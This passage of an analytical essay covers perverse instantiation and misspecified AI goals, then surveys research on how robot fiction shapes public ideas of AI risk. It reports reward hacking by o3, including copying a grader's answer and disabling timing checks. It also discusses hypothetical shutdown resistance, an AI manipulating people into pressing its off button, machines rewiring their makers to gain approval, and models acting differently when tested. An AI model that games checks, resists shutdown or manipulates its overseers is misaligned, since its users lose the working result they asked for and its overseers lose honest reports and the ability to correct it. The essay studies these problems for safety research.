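- *Literalness*: it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values, so it acts in ways that seem to people to lack common sense.

The thought experiment is useful for testing moral theories. A philosopher may say that only pleasure matters while privately expecting a pleasant version of ordinary life. The Golem Genie does exactly what the theory recommends, so anyone horrified by the result learns that they also value something else. The test works whether or not anybody could build such a machine.

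Danaher, in another commentary for the IEET, called the golem genie a "clever thought experiment". A commenter on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, 'The Singularity and Machine Ethics'*, a post about an earlier version of the paper, thought the genie "seems forced". The commenter also preferred "super optimizer" to "superintelligence" because it would give ordinary readers a more accurate impression.

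The name "Golem Genie" is misleading because it suggests a machine that doesn't understand its orders. Pratchett's golems ruin the dishes because they don't understand what polishing is for, but a machine that can reshape reality presumably does understand such things. "Literalness" could mean that a machine can't make sense of a vague order, or that it understands the order but acts on a precise goal that someone programmed into it earlier. Only the second meaning fits a superintelligent machine.

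### Russell's forgotten variables

Stuart Russell explained edge instantiation without a genie, a golem or any other servant. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), he considered a system that optimises a function of *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. Such a system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

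For example, suppose a program divides 12 hours of staff time a day at a bakery between baking, cleaning and rest. Each hour of baking produces 20 loaves. There are three variables, so *n* is 3. If the objective depends only on the hours of baking, *k* is 1. The table shows what the program does with various instructions:

| Instruction | Baking | Cleaning | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake as many loaves as possible | 12 | 0 | 0 |
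| The same, with at least 2 hours of cleaning | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Bake 160 loaves, with an oven that never fails | 8 | any split of the other 4 hours | any split of the other 4 hours |
| Make it as likely as possible that there are at least 160 loaves, with an oven that may fail | 12 | 0 | 0 |

With the first instruction, the program cuts cleaning and rest to zero because every hour spent on them means 20 fewer loaves. When the owner adds a rule about cleaning, only rest goes to zero. Variables that don't affect the number of loaves, such as the colour of the walls, needn't take extreme values, so Russell was right to say "often" and not "always".

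The third instruction shows a further limit. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post about Russell's statement, says "It is not immediately obvious that this is true", because the statement might not hold when a system only needs to reach plausible values. The bakery needs eight hours to bake 160 loaves, so the program has no reason to take away anybody's rest. But if the oven is unreliable, every extra hour of baking makes the bakery a little more likely to reach 160. The program then sets the same extreme schedule for a modest target as it would if told to bake as much as possible.

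Russell said his point was essentially the old story of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". *The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) quotes more of the statement, including Russell's remark that people had made many unconvincing arguments about machines spontaneously developing consciousness and evil intent.

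The tales are easy to remember, but they leave out the search for a high score. Midas's wish was disastrous as he worded it, and nobody searched for an extreme way to grant it. A malicious genie does search, but for whatever will hurt the wisher. The bakery program reaches a bad schedule even though the owner's request isn't careless or absurd and the program isn't cruel. The owner can also learn from this example to check which variables the objective omits and whether they compete with the ones it includes.

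### Soares and the broom

In 2017 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, used the sorcerer's apprentice in more detail in a talk at Google, transcribed as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He preferred a picture of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* to the usual picture of the Terminator, and said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic".

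He imagined that Mickey had written the broom's program, with the same scoring rule as the cauldron-filling robot in Yudkowsky's Stanford talk a year earlier. Soares then wrote out a few of the things Mickey actually cares about:

- a full cauldron: 1
- an empty cauldron: 0
- a flooded workshop: −10
- somebody dies: −1,000,000
- the result is funny: +0.2

The real list would be far longer. The broom's program contains only the first two items, so it keeps carrying water in case the cauldron has a leak. Soares's list extends Yudkowsky's example by including the omitted variables that Russell described.

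Soares added that Mickey can't just stop the broom, because it has the same reason to protect itself as Asimov's Machines do. The obvious remedy is to give the broom 1 point for being suspended once somebody presses a button. But suppose the broom thinks it has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron if nobody presses the button, and a 99.9% chance of suspending itself if somebody does. Its expected score is then 0.95 with the button off and 0.999 with it on, so it will try to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by frightening them.

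Its designers could remove this temptation by adding a correction, θ, to the score for suspension:

θ = best expected score when working − best expected score when suspended

Here θ is 0.95 − 0.999, or −0.049. The broom now expects 0.95 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no incentive to influence that choice. But it also has no incentive to keep the button working. It would accept an upgrade that deleted the button from its program, or build a helper that ignored the button. Soares wanted a broom that people could switch off, that wouldn't influence their choice, and that would keep the switch working. MIRI's researchers had found no formula that met all these conditions.

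In *Fantasia*, the broom carries water because of a spell and shows no sign of calculating probabilities. Soares added the calculation himself, so the realism he claimed belongs to his imaginary program. The program's behaviour also depends on its always seeking a higher expected score. A broom designed to stop once it was 99% sure the cauldron was full would not flood the workshop.

### Would a clever machine know what we meant?

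Readers object that a machine as clever as Bostrom's smile-maximiser would know what its makers meant, and the same objection applies to all these stories. Loosemore made this case at length against the "Maverick Nanny", an AI that tries to make everyone happy by putting them on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. He thought a person who proposed this plan would seem insane, and found it odd to call a machine that proposed it superintelligent.

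Loosemore traced the mistake to what he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, the assumption that an AI will never question a conclusion it has reached. He argued that any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and its searches stop early. He wrote that the scenario makes sense only if the Nanny replies "I don't care" when the programmers tell it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error. He considered that reply a contradiction in a machine that knows it can be wrong.

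In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker called such scenarios "self-refuting". He thought they require people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He considered the ability to balance conflicting goals and interpret a speaker's intentions part of intelligence, so engineers could not forget to install it.

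Rob Bensinger of MIRI had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's objection in 2013 with the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. Bostrom later gave much the same reply, but Bensinger also made a point about timing. The programmers have to write an AI's goals at the start, when they don't fully understand human values. The AI may come to understand those values better than they do, but it will still act on the goals they wrote. It would replace those goals with better ones only if the original program gave it a reason to.

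A small table makes the difference between knowing and caring easier to see. Suppose an AI with the goal of producing smiles compares two plans:

| Plan | Expected smiles | Chance that its makers approve |
|---|---|---|
| Tell jokes | 1 billion | 99% |
| Paralyse faces | 8 billion | 0.1% |

Both columns contain beliefs about the world, and a very intelligent machine would get both right. If its goal depends only on smiles, it acts on the first column, however accurate the second is. Loosemore conflated doubts about facts with doubts about goals. A machine can allow for errors in its arithmetic and accept that its makers regret their choice of goal without being programmed to respect that regret. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, explains that on Yudkowsky's view the AI would hear and understand the protests but carry on.

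The makers could include approval in the goal by multiplying the two columns. Jokes would then score 0.99 billion and paralysis 0.008 billion. But the machine could score 8 billion by altering its makers' brains so that they approved of paralysis. Yudkowsky had raised this possibility, and Loosemore had a good answer to part of it. He wondered why a machine that has to ask its makers before it acts would rewire them before asking. The makers could make asking a fixed step in every plan, so that the machine could not trade it against smiles, much as Weld and Etzioni's planner would not delete a file without a copy. They would still have to rule out misleading descriptions, flattery and other ways to get a yes.

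In his essay, Pinker drew the same distinction between intelligence and goals that Bensinger relied on. A few pages before calling the scenarios self-refuting, he argued that robots won't want to rule the world, because "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." If intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, it doesn't bring a desire to carry out people's intentions either, even in a robot smart enough to interpret them.

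Pinker's point about testing is stronger. Engineers develop machines gradually and change them when they fail, and he reported that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents fell by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the 20th century. Much of that improvement came from studying accidents, so the method works best when a failure is visible and leaves people able to fix it. It would be less effective on a machine that behaves well while it is weak, as in Bostrom's example, or one that recognises when it is being tested.

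Human behavior is real evidence that a mind can understand the purpose behind its design without adopting it. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) quotes MIRI's comparison with humans, who know that natural selection made sex pleasant because it leads to children but use contraceptives anyway. MIRI acknowledged that selection never intended anything, but the example shows that knowing where a desire came from needn't change it.

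Bensinger's reply establishes that a machine could know what its makers intended and not care, which defeats the claim that the stories contradict themselves. It doesn't show that AI developers will build such a machine. The slogan says "doesn't care", but the argument supports only "might not", and the outcome depends on how people build the machine. Loosemore expected useful AIs to consist of many simple parts that satisfy large numbers of weak constraints together, so that context would influence their goals as well as their beliefs. He noted that seven billion people already worked this way, while no general intelligence based on logic existed. Modern neural networks are much closer to his description than to a program that maximises a short formula.

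Loosemore went too far when he predicted that even a badly designed logical AI would notice its own flaw and rebuild itself to be safe. To do that, it would need to regard its goal as a flaw. A smile-maximiser would have a good reason to correct an error it found in its reasoning, because the correction would help it produce more smiles.

### The argument from language models

Bensinger assumed that people would have to write an AI's goals before it could understand human language well. Language models reversed that order, because they learn about human life from text before anyone trains them to carry out tasks. In October 2023 Barnett argued that this should make MIRI's researchers somewhat more optimistic.

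Barnett separated three questions that are easy to confuse: whether an AI understands human values, whether people can specify those values in a form a machine can use, and whether the AI cares about them. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligent machine to understand human values. But he thought MIRI had also described specification as difficult, and cited the Outcome Pump and Soares's broom as examples. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that March, could tell users which outcomes were good or bad about as reliably as an ordinary person. Developers might soon be able to describe an outcome to a model, ask for its judgement and use the answer as a measure of human value.

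In replies to Barnett, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The complexity of wishes mattered to him because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, which he thought much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. Barnett's answer, as another participant summarised it, was that if GPT-4 already contains a good account of human values, a programmer no longer needs to write one and can use a very short instruction for the machine to ask GPT-4 what is good.

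A critic replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model inside the system could read everything relevant and answer questions about every step. This is a real advantage, but the model's good advice helps only if the rest of the system follows it, so the problem of getting the system to care remains.

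The judge also has to stay reliable when a strong optimiser searches for the plans it rates highest. Suppose a model judges plans correctly except for one in 10,000, which it greatly overrates. People who ask it about a few ordinary plans will probably never notice. But a million plans will include about 100 overrated ones, and an optimiser that picks the highest-rated plan may well pick one of them. GPT-4's good answers to everyday moral questions are therefore strong evidence that people can specify values for everyday use, but weaker evidence that they can do so for a machine with enormous power.

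Barnett was right that some expectations had changed. He quoted Bensinger's admission that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would reach GPT-4's level of language so early, before it matched people at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. By 2023 a machine could understand many English sentences without controlling the Earth's destiny. This gives developers years to use and study machines that understand people but aren't yet superintelligent. It is still consistent with the claim that a superintelligence would understand people.

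A year later, Barnett restated the argument in terms of behaviour. He wrote that language models usually do what their users mean instead of carrying a literal instruction to an extreme. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also considered the possibility that GPT-4 only predicts what moral people would say and doesn't care about morality. He found it more plausible that the model's good behaviour was genuine, but added that this doesn't guarantee smarter machines will be easy to align.

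### What the models did with their knowledge

Later evidence of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task, weakens Barnett's generalisation. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, described several cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring program had already calculated, returned it as its own, and disabled the code that made the timing accurate. When METR asked models about such behaviour, they could say that it wasn't what their users wanted, and they disapproved of cheating.

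This contradicts the picture of a golem that ruins the dishes because it doesn't know what polishing is for. The models understood the request well enough to describe how they had departed from it. Their behavior supports Bensinger's claim that understanding an intention isn't enough to make a machine act on it, even when the machine has learned about human wishes from vast amounts of text. Loosemore and Pinker treated this kind of failure as close to impossible, at least for a very intelligent machine.

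The cases also differ from the tales in a way that neither side had emphasised. A golem or genie obeys the letter of its master's order. The user in METR's test asked for a fast program, and o3 violated both the letter and the spirit of that request by not writing one. It satisfied the scoring program instead. These cases count as perverse instantiation if the model's goal is to get a high score, but they look more like ordinary disobedience if its goal is whatever the user asked for.

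Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers favoured another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favoured. Each version had learned both preferences, so ignorance doesn't explain the change. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for high-scoring behaviour, had apparently led the model to give more weight to the grader's preferences.

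The study followed one run of one model, and the researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting beliefs. It shows that training can shift a model towards trying to satisfy whatever scores its work, but not how often this happens in products that have also had safety training. It also doesn't show that such models pursue a goal to the extremes Muehlhauser and Helm imagined. A model that cheats on a programming test may stop once it has its score, while their Golem Genie would go on to rearrange the universe.

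## Did robot stories distort public ideas of AI risk?

OpenAI's o3 cheated on METR's programming test but showed no sign of resentment or ambition. The machines in the best-known films about AI have plenty of both. People who blame those films for public misunderstanding of AI risk make two different claims.

One claim is that robot stories misdirect people by teaching them to fear machines that hate humans or want to rule them, so that they overlook machines that pursue a badly specified goal. Yudkowsky made this claim when he said that films spread the adversarial attitude. If he was right, people who expect a dangerous AI to be hostile will watch for hostility, and a machine like Bostrom's smile-maximiser, which is helpful while it is weak, will reassure them.

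The other claim, dismissal, is that people don't take the danger seriously because it sounds like a film. Misdirection, by contrast, makes people afraid of the wrong thing. Both could happen, even in the same person, if someone pictures AI risk as a robot army and laughs at it.

Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist, made a related claim about experts. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College, Wilks (2019) argued that science fiction had helped motivate Bostrom's revival of the idea of superintelligence. He called Bostrom's book "much more akin to science fiction" than to technical or philosophical analysis. He traced Bostrom's machine that cooperates only while it is weak to HAL, because HAL also had a fixed goal that its crew didn't know about. He advised readers of frightening articles about AI to ask first whether the author understands the technology, since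 an author who doesn't may be no better at prediction than H. G. Wells or Jules Verne.

A resemblance to HAL is weak evidence of influence, and an idea that came from a film could still be correct. The lecture is more useful as an example of how an expert can misread Bostrom. Wilks complained that Bostrom never explains where a superintelligence's final values would come from or "why they should be hostile to humans". But the smile-maximiser gets its goal from its programmers and isn't hostile to anybody. Wilks seems to have mistaken a warning about a badly specified goal for one about an enemy, and then held its likeness to fiction against it. He also had objections unrelated to fiction, such as that Bostrom paid too little attention to machine learning.

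### False facts from invented stories

Yudkowsky based his explanation of misdirection on general findings about memory. Psychologists have tested a closely related idea, that readers pick up false beliefs from stories they know are fictional.

In *Learning errors from fiction*, Marsh and Fazio (2006) gave students stories that contained factual errors and later tested their knowledge. In the first of three experiments, warning students about the errors did not reduce their reliance on the stories. In the second, everyone received a warning, and some students read stories written for 11- and 12-year-olds. These students relied on the errors just as much as the others, although the easier text should have left them more attention for spotting mistakes. In the third, students had to check every sentence for an error as they read, and this reduced their reliance on the errors. Even then, according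 to Dreyer's (2013) summary of the study, about 5% of the errors that students noticed still appeared in their test answers.

These experiments are good evidence of causation because the researchers controlled what the students read. They show that knowing a story is fiction does not fully protect a reader from absorbing its errors. But those errors concerned facts that anyone can look up, unlike the question of what a superintelligent machine would want.

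It isn't clear whether this makes robot stories more or less misleading than the stories in the experiments. *Learning misinformation from fictional sources*, a later study, describes two possible, opposite effects of fiction. Readers absorbed in a story may stop drawing on what they already know and so miss mistakes. They also concentrate on how the events fit together, so they may not remember incidental facts, including false ones. The second effect would offer little protection against *The Terminator*, since the machine's hostility is central to the plot. But viewers can dismiss a plot more easily than a stray fact, because they know plots are made up.

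Fiction can change political attitudes too. In three experiments reported in *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it, which is the effect critics usually assume. A robot film's theme is therefore not a reliable guide to what its viewers will come to believe.

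### Killer robots and pictures of Skynet

In 2018 the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter published an experiment on whether science fiction affects opinions about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using films to frighten the public.

Young and Carpenter describe the experiment in Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain their research. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied two things:

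- *The name.* They compared attitudes to "killer robots" with attitudes to the same weapons under a neutral name.
- *The order.* Half the sample said which science fiction films and series they had seen before giving an opinion on the weapons, which brought the films to mind. The other half answered the questions about films afterwards.

Neither change had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more than others did, and the most devoted viewers opposed them even more when the questions about films came first.

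The researchers chose the order of the questions, so the reminder probably caused the extra opposition among devoted viewers. But because they did not control how many films people had seen, it is unclear whether the films lead fans to oppose the weapons or whether the kind of person who enjoys such films would dislike the weapons anyway.

The lack of an overall effect is also weaker evidence than it looks. With about 500 people in each half, a simple comparison of percentages could easily miss a difference of three or four points. And if nearly every American already associates armed robots with *The Terminator*, a reminder would change little, even if the film had influenced them strongly years earlier.

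Few of those surveyed gave science fiction as a reason for opposing autonomous weapons. Most gave moral or tactical reasons, and Carpenter concluded elsewhere that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, whatever campaigners call them. The study can't settle whether robot stories misdirected public concern about AI, partly because people don't always know where their fears come from. A simpler reason is that opposing autonomous weapons is a reasonable position and doesn't show a misunderstanding of how AI might go wrong.

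In a larger experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Each person read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. The researchers also randomly assigned people to see pictures of virtual assistants (Siri and Alexa), two friendly household robots, film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron from the *Avengers* films) or no pictures. Everyone then rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

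The pictures alone had no significant effect and accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in support. The text mattered slightly more. Average support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one.

Pictures did make a difference in combination with text, but this explained only about 1% of the variation. Support was highest, at 2.70, when people read the hopeful sentence and saw Siri and Alexa. It was lowest, at 2.22, when they read the frightening sentence and saw the film villains. These two groups differed in both text and picture, so the gap of 0.48 can't be attributed to the villains alone.

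Seeing a single picture is a mild treatment compared with watching a two-hour film, let alone decades of films. Bingaman and colleagues also measured whether people supported AI, not what they thought might go wrong with it.

In a University of Delaware survey of 1,900 American adults, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch any. This is a correlation, so films may make technology exciting even when the machines are villains, or people who already like technology may choose to watch science fiction. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these films simply make their audience afraid of AI.

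### What people picture

For *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people from an online panel chosen to represent the British population. Of the 622 who explained in their own words what AI is, 42% gave a plausible account of computers that think, learn or decide, and 25% mentioned robots. The researchers worried that imagining AI with a body might lead people to think about armed robots rather than problems such as biased algorithms.

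They then asked about eight hopes and fears, four of which appear below. People answered on ten-point scales, and the last two columns count only those who chose one of the three most extreme points.

| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Machines replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
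| People prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |

Over half of people had heard of the idea that machines could replace them, and only a fifth had heard of the idea that they could come to prefer AI to human company, but they were equally worried about both. Familiarity therefore doesn't explain much about how worried people were, at least for these two ideas.

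Cave and colleagues called the first idea in the table "Uprising", but respondents saw only the statement that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Someone worried by that could have been thinking of Skynet, Colossus, or Asimov's well-meaning Machines. The survey also did not test where the ideas came from. Fourteen respondents mentioned fiction when explaining AI, most often Spielberg's *A.I.*, but the researchers had not asked for their sources.

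A 2017 survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found a similar concern with physical machines. *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* (Rodriguez, 2017) reports that people were more afraid of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. This result would be expected if films had taught people to fear robots, but also if people were aware that cars can injure them.

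Interviews can show more about how people use stories. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 Budapest university students in non-technical subjects, 30 in 2021–22 and another 30 in 2024–25, after ChatGPT appeared. They asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately asked them what they expected to happen.

Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without prompting. They described bad futures vividly, often drawing on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, with robots fighting humans or ruling them as dictators. The good futures they described were vague or modest, such as better healthcare and robots that wash the dishes. Some students had picked up the plots without seeing the films. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

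But most of the students did not expect these bad futures to happen. They usually thought films contained some truth but exaggerated it. Only two students considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. The results partly support Yudkowsky, because many students thought first of invented machines. But the results also suggest he overstated how far people treat a film as if it had happened.

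The second group of students relied less on films and more on their own experience with programs such as ChatGPT. Vicsek and Pinter think this experience has started to compete with fiction. That is plausible, but the two groups were different people interviewed about three years apart, and news coverage of AI changed a great deal in that time. The sample was also small, young and educated, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

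### "It sounds like science fiction"

Vicsek and Pinter also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because they resemble film plots. Many students imagined disasters but placed them 100 to 200 years away, which made them seem less urgent. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more positive about AI. But these students were discounting film plots, and the interviews don't show that anyone rejected a serious warning because it resembled a film such as *The Terminator*.

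Some prominent dismissals of AI risk don't depend on fiction. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debate handles extreme risks, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. It also quotes a *Washington Post* article that traced the worry to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture" and cited critics who compared it to religion. These writers objected that the risk was speculative and took attention from more urgent problems, and they might have said the same if there had been no robot films.

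In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, many experts complained that popular stories distract the public from what AI can currently do. One extended the complaint to Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, whose books contain "wonderful stories" that make extreme risks easy to discuss. The expert pointed out that a risk isn't the greatest just because it is easy to discuss.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. This is strong evidence that such headlines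 don't distract people from immediate harms. A film could have a different effect, since it holds people's attention for much longer and doesn't claim to be true.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe) had the least in every demographic group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't relate extinction to their own lives. Any of these could make a person ignore the risk without the influence of science fiction, which the paper doesn't give as a cause.

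It is also not hard to persuade a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% among people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. The estimates of those who knew least about the subject tended to rise most. But these people had come to a talk on AI risk and their median estimate was already 50%, so they were not the people most likely to dismiss the risk.

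### What the polls don't ask

Polling suggests that most Americans do not dismiss the danger of AI as science fiction. In a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University, 38% of respondents were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) quotes this result alongside five random-sample surveys of general attitudes to AI, all of which found more negative views than positive ones.

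That 73% expressed concern is strong evidence that outright dismissal isn't widespread. It is weaker evidence that people take the risk seriously in practice, because they can say they are concerned without doing anything about it, and they can be "somewhat concerned" about a danger they think is very unlikely.

Films are unlikely to be the main cause of recent changes in public attitudes toward AI. Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. *The Terminator* was almost forty years old when the number jumped. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and the news about it are likelier causes, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. Old films may still have influenced what people thought of when they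 read that news.

News could spread the same images as films. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as a source of social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. This is another correlation, but it shows why a study of films also has to account for what people read.

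None of these polls separates fear of a malicious machine from fear of a machine that follows its goal too well. Quinnipiac's question mentions a threat to human survival but not how it would arise, and Pew's question is about daily life. Someone who has just read Bostrom could give the same answers as someone who has just watched *The Terminator*. The claim that stories made the public fear the wrong kind of machine is therefore untested on its central point.

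One reason may be that pollsters avoid technical questions. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the survey researcher Eileen Yam said that pollsters ask the general public about broad attitudes and avoid terms such as "algorithmic bias". Even so, around a fifth of people say they are not sure on some questions.

A poll could separate the two fears in plain language. It might ask people to suppose that a very advanced AI caused a disaster, and then to choose the likeliest reason:

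- it had come to hate people or want power over them;
- it carried out its instructions in a way that nobody intended;
- somebody used it to do harm;
- not sure.

If most people chose hatred or power, the public would hold the picture Yudkowsky complained about. That would not show that they got it from films, because the evolved suspicion of rivals he described could produce the same answer.

The closest existing research is about whether people think of AI as conscious. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of several short definitions of AI. The two most effective helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data and made them less likely to focus on it as sentient or conscious. So a brief explanation can reduce at least some misconceptions. But people who stop thinking of AI as conscious may feel safer without having learned that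 an unconscious machine can pursue a harmful goal.

### A first grasp of the problem

Familiar stories may instead have given people a useful start. *The Terminator* is wrong about the motive, but its viewers learn that a powerful machine might act against the people who built it and be hard to stop. Without the films, many people might have had no picture of the risk at all, rather than a more accurate one.

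Vicsek and Pinter's interviews offer some support for this. Students often treated films as thought experiments rather than forecasts, and some valued them for raising questions about control and dependence. About a third used a title such as *The Matrix* as shorthand for a scenario. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of English-language research published up to 2025, similarly concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI, but that its effects on non-experts are complex and depend heavily on context.

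How useful the start is depends on which stories people remember, and which parts of them. One student imagined robots doing everything for us until people were no longer useful and sat at home all day, as in the animated film *WALL-E*. Nobody hates anyone in this scenario, which is close to "With Folded Hands". The student didn't mention the spaceship's autopilot in *WALL-E*, which would have been an even better example because it keeps the passengers from returning to Earth while following an old order.

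An experiment could compare the two possibilities directly by adapting the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Participants in that study answered questions about AI, read a packet of material and answered again. The packets differed in whether they described AI as if it were a person. Researchers could replace them with a story about a hostile robot, a story about an over-protective one, a plain explanation of perverse instantiation and something unrelated to AI. Everyone would then read an unfamiliar case, such as an order to keep a warehouse free of accidents, and say how it might go wrong.

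If people who read the hostile-robot story did worse at this than people who read the unrelated text, that would be good evidence that the story misdirected them. If they did better, the story would have helped despite having the wrong villain. The over-protective robot story could justify using fiction for teaching only if it worked about as well as the plain explanation, or if its readers remembered the point for longer, which could be checked by testing them again a few months later.
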